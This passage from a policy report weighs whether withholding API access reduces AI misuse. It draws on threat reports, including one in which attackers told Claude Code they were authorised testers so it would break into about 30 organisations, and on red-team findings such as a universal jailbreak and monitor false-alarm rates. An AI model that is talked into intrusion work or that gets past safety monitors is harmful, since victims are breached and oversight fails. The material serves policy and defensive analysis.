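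The first measure restricted who could use the feature, and the second restricted what it could do. The images on X would have been the same if xAI had not sold an API.

### Coding agents

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 80% had misused Claude Code. This figure does not clearly separate chat access from API access, because customers can run Claude Code with either a subscription or an API key.

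The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or likely damage. People who used only the chat product, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable scores, even though the formula adds points for using an API or a coding agent. The chat users therefore seem to have scored higher on other factors. But the study included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it may have left out chat users who asked one or two harmful questions and stopped.

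The kind of help people asked for predicted their score better than their route of access did. Of the 832 people, 560 wanted help developing malware, and a person can copy that kind of code out of a chat window. The 54 who used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

One attacker got the maximum score of 100. It was the group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to the Chinese state. According to Insurance Business' *Anthropic AI used in state backed hacking*, Anthropic called it the first publicly documented espionage campaign driven largely by autonomous AI.

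The attackers connected Claude Code to widely available security-testing tools and pointed it at about 30 organisations. They told Claude they worked for a security company carrying out authorised tests. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke into systems, collected login details and explored the victims' networks, often without a person choosing the next step. The attackers set the strategy and directed the final copying of data.

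Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it determined the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and warned the victims and the authorities. By then the attackers had broken into a few of their targets, including government bodies.

Guru and colleagues note that this group used 30 catalogued hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages with little supervision. An API customer could have built the same software, but these attackers used Claude Code, so closing the API while keeping the coding agent would have hardly hindered them.

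Others have since worked in a similar way, including a Russian espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2026. The group used Claude Code to run much of its operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, altered it.

A group in northern Yemen also used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code and another reviewing it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, partly because the group hid what the software was for. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

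The table gives the route of access for six of Anthropic's 2026 misuse cases. The company chose cases that were notable or new, so the table shows the range of routes but not how common each one is.

| Case | Route | Reported extent |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware aimed at Iranians | Free Claude.ai accounts | Tools built and tested, no live attacks through Claude |
| Russian espionage | Claude Code | More than 20 organisations targeted |
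| Rocket guidance in Yemen | Claude Code | One field test, which apparently failed |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | API, through 29 accounts | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories |
| Attacks on European political groups | Stolen API keys | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Data theft and extortion by the ShinyHunters collective | Attackers' own accounts and victims' API keys | Over a terabyte of data from one victim |

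An API sometimes adds little to what a chat product allows, as in the Bangladeshi case. One man used a program to ask Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions, for videos aimed at rural voters, so 1,500 headlines took about 100 batches. He could have typed those requests into a chat window in a few days, though the API saved him that work and sent the results straight to his video software.

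### Stolen and resold access

An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends to show it may use the account. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the customer's expense. Customers sometimes leave keys in public code, mobile apps or websites, where criminals search for them. Chat passwords are also valuable to criminals, but people seldom publish them by accident.

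In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, news outlets and think tanks, using only stolen keys. The hacktivist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign-management service alone. Anthropic attributes the whole operation, including a search engine for looking up individuals in the stolen data, to one person.

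Safeguards that depend on knowing the customer fail when a key is stolen. An identity check verifies the key's owner, not the thief, and a ban penalises a company that has done nothing wrong. The ShinyHunters affiliates, who steal data and threaten to publish it, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

In an earlier case, Microsoft discovered in July 2024 that a group was using keys stolen from customers of its Azure OpenAI service, through which it sells OpenAI's models. The group had written software to get around the service's filters and sold access to others, who made sexual images, including images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft cancelled the group's access, strengthened its safeguards and sued in December 2024. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the defendants,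 who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

These cases are the best evidence in the records for withholding an API. If a developer issues no API keys, its customers cannot leave them in public code, and a thief cannot hide among a large company's automated requests. But criminals also steal session tokens, which keep a person logged in to an account, so a chat-only service would still have some stolen accounts.

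Brokers collect both keys and session tokens and sell them to resellers, who use each one until it stops working. Some resellers also cheat their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, sent the requests to a different model, and stole its customers' Anthropic login details to sell. Advertisements for cheap Claude access are therefore poor evidence of how many people use Claude this way.

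Figures on the size of the market are scarce, but one case reported by Anthropic gives some idea of the demand. A Russian-speaking criminal broke into an AI company's testing system, took its keys for several developers' models, and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal was trying to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed.

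By autumn 2026, resold access had become a concern for governments. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) covered a warning published that day by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it attributed largely to automated attack software, originally written for security testing, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One such program was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

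The agency groups open models and resellers together in its explanation, and Martin gives no breakdown. The breakdown matters because closing APIs would cut off the resellers' supply of keys but not affect the open models. The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that their tools were noisy and easy to detect, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Potential victims may therefore be able to do more about these attacks than AI developers can.

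### What refused users turn to

OpenAI has published a rare record of what one user did after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of October the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

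The refusal did not stop the campaign. It may have made the planning slower or worse, but the record doesn't show that. The user's other reports described a much larger programme with hundreds of staff and its own copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models. The staff may have used those models instead of ChatGPT for the Takaichi plan, or written it themselves. The campaign seems to have achieved little. The posts OpenAI found had few views, and the user reported that social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

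OpenAI would not have learned that the campaign had gone ahead if the user had not come back to the same account. A ban after the first request would have deprived the programme of a tool, but it would also have prevented OpenAI from observing the programme. Developers face this trade-off whenever they decide how quickly to ban someone.

Many people who misuse AI already have more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described Chinese operators who had apparently used, or tried to use, models from OpenAI and another American company. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reported that such combinations were becoming more common. A Chinese defence researcher caught by Anthropic ran a model on a private network alongside Claude while building electronic warfare software. Losing one account would only inconvenience someone who already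 has a substitute running.

In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence team reported a more direct example of substitution, involving malware that calls a model while it runs and therefore needs an API. One experimental program called Gemini to rewrite its own code. Another, which Russian military hackers used against Ukraine, called a version of Qwen hosted by the company Hugging Face. Google could cut off the first program's access to Gemini, but closing Gemini's API would not have affected the second.

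Some malicious users still choose closed models over open ones. The two Chinese operations in OpenAI's June 2026 report used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, which is not available in China, although they could have used Chinese models. OpenAI does not know why. They may have wanted better English, or a convenient product that could also make images. The trade in stolen Claude keys suggests that some criminals also think a closed model is worth the trouble, at least when they don't have to pay for its use.

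That preference may weaken as open models improve. In late 2026, the best of them were some months behind the best closed models. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make its Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

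Removing the material therefore eliminated less than a fifth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, so they can't explain why attacks began to rise in September, but attackers can now use them without risking a ban. The removal was still worth trying because it is one of the few safeguards that remain after a user downloads a model, though the user can undo it by training the missing knowledge back in.

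A casual user who is refused may give up rather than run a large model themselves, which takes expensive hardware or a rented server. But someone who gives up leaves no trace except the refusal, so threat reports contain many more people who kept trying than people who stopped.

### What the records leave out

Threat reports include only people who got caught, and often only the most interesting cases. Detection also varies by route. API misuse is easier to miss when the attacker works through a customer's application, a stolen key or an account with zero data retention. Misuse of open-weight models that people run themselves barely appears in the records, however common it is.

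Developers often need outside help to detect misuse, even in their own products. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian scam ring after a lead from WhatsApp, and one of its Russian cases after a lead from Meta. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes someone in a phishing group who registered for ChatGPT with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages, a link the group could have avoided by using a new address.

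Developers may also see only a small part of an operation. Bot Mutiny states that the Russian group OpenAI exposed in October 2026 mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to its superiors. OpenAI mostly did not see the group creating the campaign's content, which the group might have written itself or produced with another model. A count of ChatGPT cases would include this operation, even though ChatGPT may have contributed little to the harm.

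Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In the study by Guru and colleagues, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers probably became more ambitious, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Among its 2026 cases, Anthropic found only one that involved misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, a case of distillation. The stronger safeguards on those models may be the reason, but Fable had been public for only part of the period, and an attacker who got past the safeguards might also have avoided detection.

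The most serious gap is in the number of users. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 of its 100 million chat users and 100 of its one million API customers. The chat product accounts for ten times as many bans, but the ban rate among API customers is ten times as high. If the developer catches half of the misuse in chat and only a tenth on the API, the true rate of misuse is 50 times as high on the API. With other assumptions, the chat product would have the higher rate.

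Developers rarely publish the figures that would settle this. They could report bans per million active accounts for each route, and run test accounts that imitate known attackers to estimate how many attackers their monitors miss. They could also report how many banned API accounts belonged to attackers and how many to customers whose keys had been stolen. The distinction matters because replacing a stolen key is a much less drastic remedy than closing the API.

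## Cases where developers held back API access

Published misuse records are not enough to show which route is safest, but release decisions show what developers believe, sometimes based on evidence they keep private. OpenAI has twice released a model in its own products before offering it through the API, and linked the delay to safety. It kept its deep research model out of the API for almost five months in 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex for 19 days in 2026. It has since turned to checking who its customers are, and now offers its most dangerous cybersecurity model through the API to those it approves.

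### Deep research and persuasion

OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports with citations, in ChatGPT on February 2, 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing deep research*, 2025). Later that month, it opened the agent to all paying subscribers and published a system card. At the time, the company was reconsidering how it assessed persuasion, the risk that people would use a model to change what others believe or do. OpenAI wrote in the card that while this work continued, "we are only deploying this model in ChatGPT, and not the API" (quoted in O'Sullivan, *What Is OpenAI's New Deep Research Feature?*, 2025).

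That sentence no longer appears in the current version of OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), where the company still says it is reconsidering its approach to persuasion but doesn't connect this with the API. Persuasion may therefore have been only part of the reason for the delay, or not the reason at all.

OpenAI's own tests gave little reason to single out deep research. The company rated the model Medium for persuasion, on a scale from Low to Critical. The PDF version of OpenAI's *Deep research system card* describes three tests. In the first, human judges had about an 80% to 90% chance of rating an argument by the model as more persuasive than one by a person on an internet forum, but the other models did about as well. In the second, deep research played a con artist and got GPT-4o to pay in 36% of conversations. In the third, it had to trick GPT-4o into saying a code word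 without realising. It succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 62% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that o3-mini had been in the API since January 31, so API customers already had access to a model that did better on this test. The second and third tests used GPT-4o as the victim, so they are a poor guide to how well any of these models would persuade people.

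OpenAI also considered deep research ill-suited to mass persuasion because it was slow, expensive to run and subject to low usage limits. The usage limits came from the ChatGPT release, which gave most subscribers 10 queries a month and those on the most expensive plan 120. An API customer might have been able to buy many more. Keeping the model in ChatGPT probably made it less useful for propaganda, though an operation that needed only a few posts would not have been much affected.

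On April 24, OpenAI began giving free users five deep research queries a month, according to *deep research のご紹介* (2025), the Japanese version of its launch post. These queries used a new lightweight version powered by a version of o4-mini, not the o3-based model that OpenAI had assessed for persuasion, so they don't show that the company was comfortable giving everyone the original model.

In late June, OpenAI opened its API for developers to run deep research from their own software. *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3*, the company's announcement, mentioned no new test or safeguard for persuasion. OpenAI had already trained the model to refuse some political persuasion tasks before the ChatGPT launch, and it may have added other measures without announcing them. It may instead have stopped treating persuasion as the same kind of risk. The web version of the system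 card now includes a table of the severe risks OpenAI tracks that omits persuasion, although the text below the table still gives the model a persuasion rating.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and automated attacks

The safety reason was clearer in the second case. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to paying ChatGPT subscribers, who could use it wherever they used Codex. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) that it was "working to safely enable API access soon". Goldman explained in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (2026) that full API access would have let customers automate the model at scale.

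GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity, the level at which a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But it could not rule it out because, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

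A small improvement can move a model up a level. OpenAI had not rated the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, as High because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI tests consistency with CVE-Bench, which requires a model to find and exploit real flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. API customers had been able to use the older model since January 14, so at least on this test, OpenAI withheld only a small gain in ability by delaying access to the newer one.

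Any paying subscriber could also leave Codex to work on a long task by itself from the first day, so some automation was available despite the delay. But subscribers couldn't build the model into their own software or serve it to their own customers.

OpenAI had meanwhile found weaknesses in its safeguards. Outside testers spent 3,526 hours trying to get past the safety reasoner, the slower of the two models that screen conversations about cybersecurity. In one campaign, they found six jailbreaks that worked on all six sample requests and 14 that worked on some. In another, they submitted 279 examples of harmful material that they thought the monitor had missed, and experts confirmed 132 of them. The UK AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It was a single message that worked on about 78% of the test requests when testers had up to 200 attempts per request.

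A subscriber could paste a one-message jailbreak into Codex, but few people would want to do this 200 times by hand, whereas API users could automate it. This is the best argument for delaying the API that can be drawn from the system card, although OpenAI doesn't make it. The company decided that the jailbreaks its testers had found were not serious enough to delay the launch, given its other safeguards, and promised to fix them.

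The monitor also raised many false alarms. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 88.8% of the risky answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky. The proportion in ordinary traffic could be quite different. Still, a company that automatically banned users on such evidence would lose many honest programmers, which helps explain why OpenAI sent some suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 instead.

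OpenAI made GPT-5.3-Codex available through the API on February 24. The changelog entry describes no added safeguards, though OpenAI had said in the system card that API customers would be able to label their end users. The 19-day delay may have been long enough to fix some of the known jailbreaks, but some of it may have been an ordinary gap between product launches. OpenAI had not rated an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, High in cybersecurity, yet it published that model's system card in November 2025 and did not add the model to the API until December 4.

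### Monitoring in Codex and through the API

When a model is available both in a product and through the API, OpenAI monitors the two differently. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells API customers that their safeguards differ from those in Codex. The table compares the measures OpenAI described for Codex when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex with its rules for the API in late 2026.

| | Codex | API, content stored | API, zero data retention |
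|---|---|---|---|
| Whose access OpenAI can limit | The account holder's | The whole organisation's, or one end user's if the customer labels its users | The same as with stored content |
| Response to a suspicious request | May send it to a less capable model | Counts towards a threshold for the user or organisation | May block the request, and also counts it towards a threshold |
| Response to repeated suspicious activity | Identity check, warning, restriction or ban | Temporary loss of access to the model | Temporary loss of access to the model |

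OpenAI deals directly with Codex users. It continually assesses each account, and users who often ask for high-risk help must verify their identity to keep access to the model's advanced abilities. Codex also runs commands in a restricted environment, without network access by default. Users can turn that restriction off, so it protects honest users from accidents more than it stops attackers. API customers have to build such restrictions into their own software.

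A company might use the API to run a cybersecurity course for 5,000 students, and one student might start attacking a real network. If the company hasn't added safety identifiers, which distinguish its users, all 5,000 could lose access. The identifiers let OpenAI cut off only that student, after human review and warnings, so the company has a strong reason to add them. In June 2026, OpenAI also gave customers a dashboard that shows which identifiers their blocked requests came from.

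OpenAI can cut off a user or organisation that crosses the threshold. For customers with zero data retention, it can also stop a single suspicious request, sometimes partway through an answer. This partly makes up for the lack of stored conversations, though a harmful plan split into harmless parts could still get through.

OpenAI has also made API keys easier to protect. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), customers have been able to set expiry dates for new keys and restrict who creates them since September. They can also limit access to particular internet addresses, so a thief who copies a key cannot use it from elsewhere. Most customers can ignore these options, and the companies that leave keys in public code are probably among the least likely to use them.

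### From the form of access to the customer's identity

On the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI started a scheme to check the people who use its models for security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. That person might be a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or an attacker who wants to exploit them, and the request could be word for word the same. Knowing who sent the request may help with this problem, which a better classifier can't solve.

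At first, the scheme mainly restored abilities the monitors might otherwise take away. Any logged-in user could use GPT-5.3-Codex, but heavy users of its riskier functions had to verify their identity. Security teams could apply by invitation for more permissive models. In August 2026, OpenAI split its programme for approved defenders, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with the outer cybersecurity filters removed. Daybreak Red, which requires separate approval, offers models trained for tasks such as testing whether a flaw can be exploited.

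The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reported how often each model completes requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login system or chaining several exploits.

| Model and form of access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

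Removing the outer filters made almost no difference because GPT-5.6 Sol still refused nearly all of these requests, while training the model to refuse less had a very large effect. OpenAI found that the specialist model was worse than plain Sol at discovering vulnerabilities and writing reports on them, and Sol through Daybreak Blue did best in the standard setting of ExploitBench. Approved customers in the higher tier mainly get a model that refuses fewer requests.

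OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers on November 5, 2026, and classifies it as Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. Under its framework, OpenAI reserves that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws entirely by themselves. Customers use GPT-6 Cyber through the API, after restricting their project to a list of internet addresses. OpenAI would have the most reason to keep this model off the API if it thought API access was the main danger. It evidently considers it safer to give a vetted customer API access than to give an unvetted one a chat window.

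OpenAI also restricts access to its biology models by customer. GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, has been generally available since September to organisations approved for internal research, and a GPT-6 version followed on October 30. Anthropic restricts by customer too. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and has since reserved its Mythos models for approved partners. The US government restricted Anthropic's leading models in 2026, then cleared the company to restore Mythos 5 for a vetted group of defenders. The Next Web calls this the template for Daybreak, though OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber months earlier.

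Developers have also given selected customers access before a general release. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in June before opening it to all API customers on July 9. In August, it delayed GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability in cybersecurity. When Astra reached the API on September 3, customers couldn't adjust its sampling temperature or see its token probabilities, though many earlier models had allowed both.

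An identity check establishes who opened an account, but the account holder may lie about their purpose, share the access or have it stolen. OpenAI has acknowledged that "models running with reduced safeguards carry risks beyond standard model usage". It therefore continues to monitor approved customers, requires legal attestations and, since September, has required a hardware security key for every individual Daybreak account. Approval covers only a particular organisation, project, model and product. It doesn't automatically include zero data retention, so a more permissive model doesn't necessarily come with less oversight.

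The risk grows when approved companies pass the capability on to their own clients. Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can build Daybreak models into the products and services they offer. OpenAI may know Cisco well but know nothing about the person using a Cisco product. A high completion rate shows that approved users get the help they ask for, but not what they do with it. To judge how well approval works, outsiders would need to know how many approved accounts attackers had taken over and how many OpenAI had suspended for misuse.

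### Costs to researchers, defenders and smaller firms

Withholding an API also keeps out people with no harmful aims. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers about the access they needed. They found that limited access strongly influenced which projects researchers chose. Some researchers had abandoned work on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models because they couldn't study those models properly.

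A chat-only release would most hinder evaluation, the testing of what models can do and how safely they behave. Bucknall and Trager found that much of this research needs only prompts and answers, but at a scale that requires automation. Closing the API would hinder research on a model's internal computations less, because that work needs access that neither a chat product nor an ordinary API provides.

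Several of the best studies of misuse, including FAR.AI's jailbreak tests and the boundary point attack, relied on automated access and would have been much harder to do through a chat window. Offering only a chat product would also slow attackers looking for the same weaknesses, but researchers report what they find, and Anthropic and OpenAI used the boundary point results to improve their defences.

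Bucknall and Trager propose a separate API for researchers the developer trusts, working on projects it considers relevant. It would provide token probabilities, fine-tuning, related versions of a model, more information about training, and versions that remain unchanged and available after a newer model comes out. The proposal depends on checking the researchers because some of these features are also the ones that help attackers most. OpenAI partly meets this need with "chat-latest", an API model that tracks the one in ChatGPT. However, the company updates it regularly, so a researcher who repeats an experiment a month later may be testing a different model.

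Security professionals lose time when they can't use the best models. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, about 100 of them signed an open letter arguing that this deprived defenders of the model without removing any real risk. The claim about risk is hard to assess, since nobody knows how many attackers the restriction also hindered. There is better evidence that defenders lose something useful. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, which an attacker could have combined to escape one of its protective barriers. Google has fixed them. OpenAI also reported more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system kernel, but it has not named the product, so outsiders can't yet check that figure.

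Trusted access reduces this problem for defenders who are admitted. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company and early partner, said the model had taken less than a day to solve problems that had gone unsolved for weeks with older models. Large companies with legal departments and established reputations can probably meet the entry requirements more easily than a two-person consultancy or a volunteer who maintains free software. OpenAI has offered $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. It announced the credits on the day it launched GPT-5.3-Codex without an API, so nobody could spend them on that model for the first 19 days.

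Small software firms face a different problem because many of them sell products built on another company's model. A chat-only release leaves them with an older model while the developer's own product has the new one. A company whose coding tool competed with Codex and depended on OpenAI's API had to wait 19 days for GPT-5.3-Codex. That delay was a minor inconvenience, but a research-software company could have lost many of its customers during almost five months without API access to deep research.

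### Commercial motives

A developer can also gain from holding back its API. New features attract subscribers, and deep research was available from $20 a month when OpenAI opened it to all paying users. The feature was also expensive to run, and a monthly quota in ChatGPT let OpenAI control how much computing power it used. O'Sullivan noted that Google offered its equivalent feature only in its web app at the time. If two competitors made the same choice and only one cited persuasion, ordinary product planning could explain much of that choice.

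OpenAI also has a commercial reason to offer API access, since it earns money from the API and customers who have to wait may switch to a competitor. The delay of Astra is therefore more convincing evidence of real concern, because OpenAI held back a flagship model without getting an exclusive ChatGPT feature in return. Bucknall and Trager attributed restricted releases in general to a mixture of commercial concerns and concerns about misuse.

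### Whether misuse fell

These cases show that OpenAI considered API access riskier than access through its own products, at least for a time and for certain models. They can't establish whether it was right, because nobody can observe how much misuse would have occurred if deep research or GPT-5.3-Codex had been in the API from the start. During both delays, attackers could use OpenAI's older models through the API, the new ones in ChatGPT or Codex, or models from other companies. OpenAI also introduced new monitoring with GPT-5.3-Codex, so the monitoring could explain any fall in abuse that month.

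The next time a developer delays API access, it could get better evidence by opening the API to a random half of its eligible customers, making the others wait a few weeks, and comparing confirmed misuse in the two groups. It would have to count misuse of older models and of the chat product too, since some people without the new API would use those instead. It would also need to monitor both groups in the same way and use test accounts to check that it was detecting misuse equally well in each. Serious misuse is rare, so a few weeks might be too short to detect a difference in it, but the developer could at least measure common abuses such as fraud and malware.
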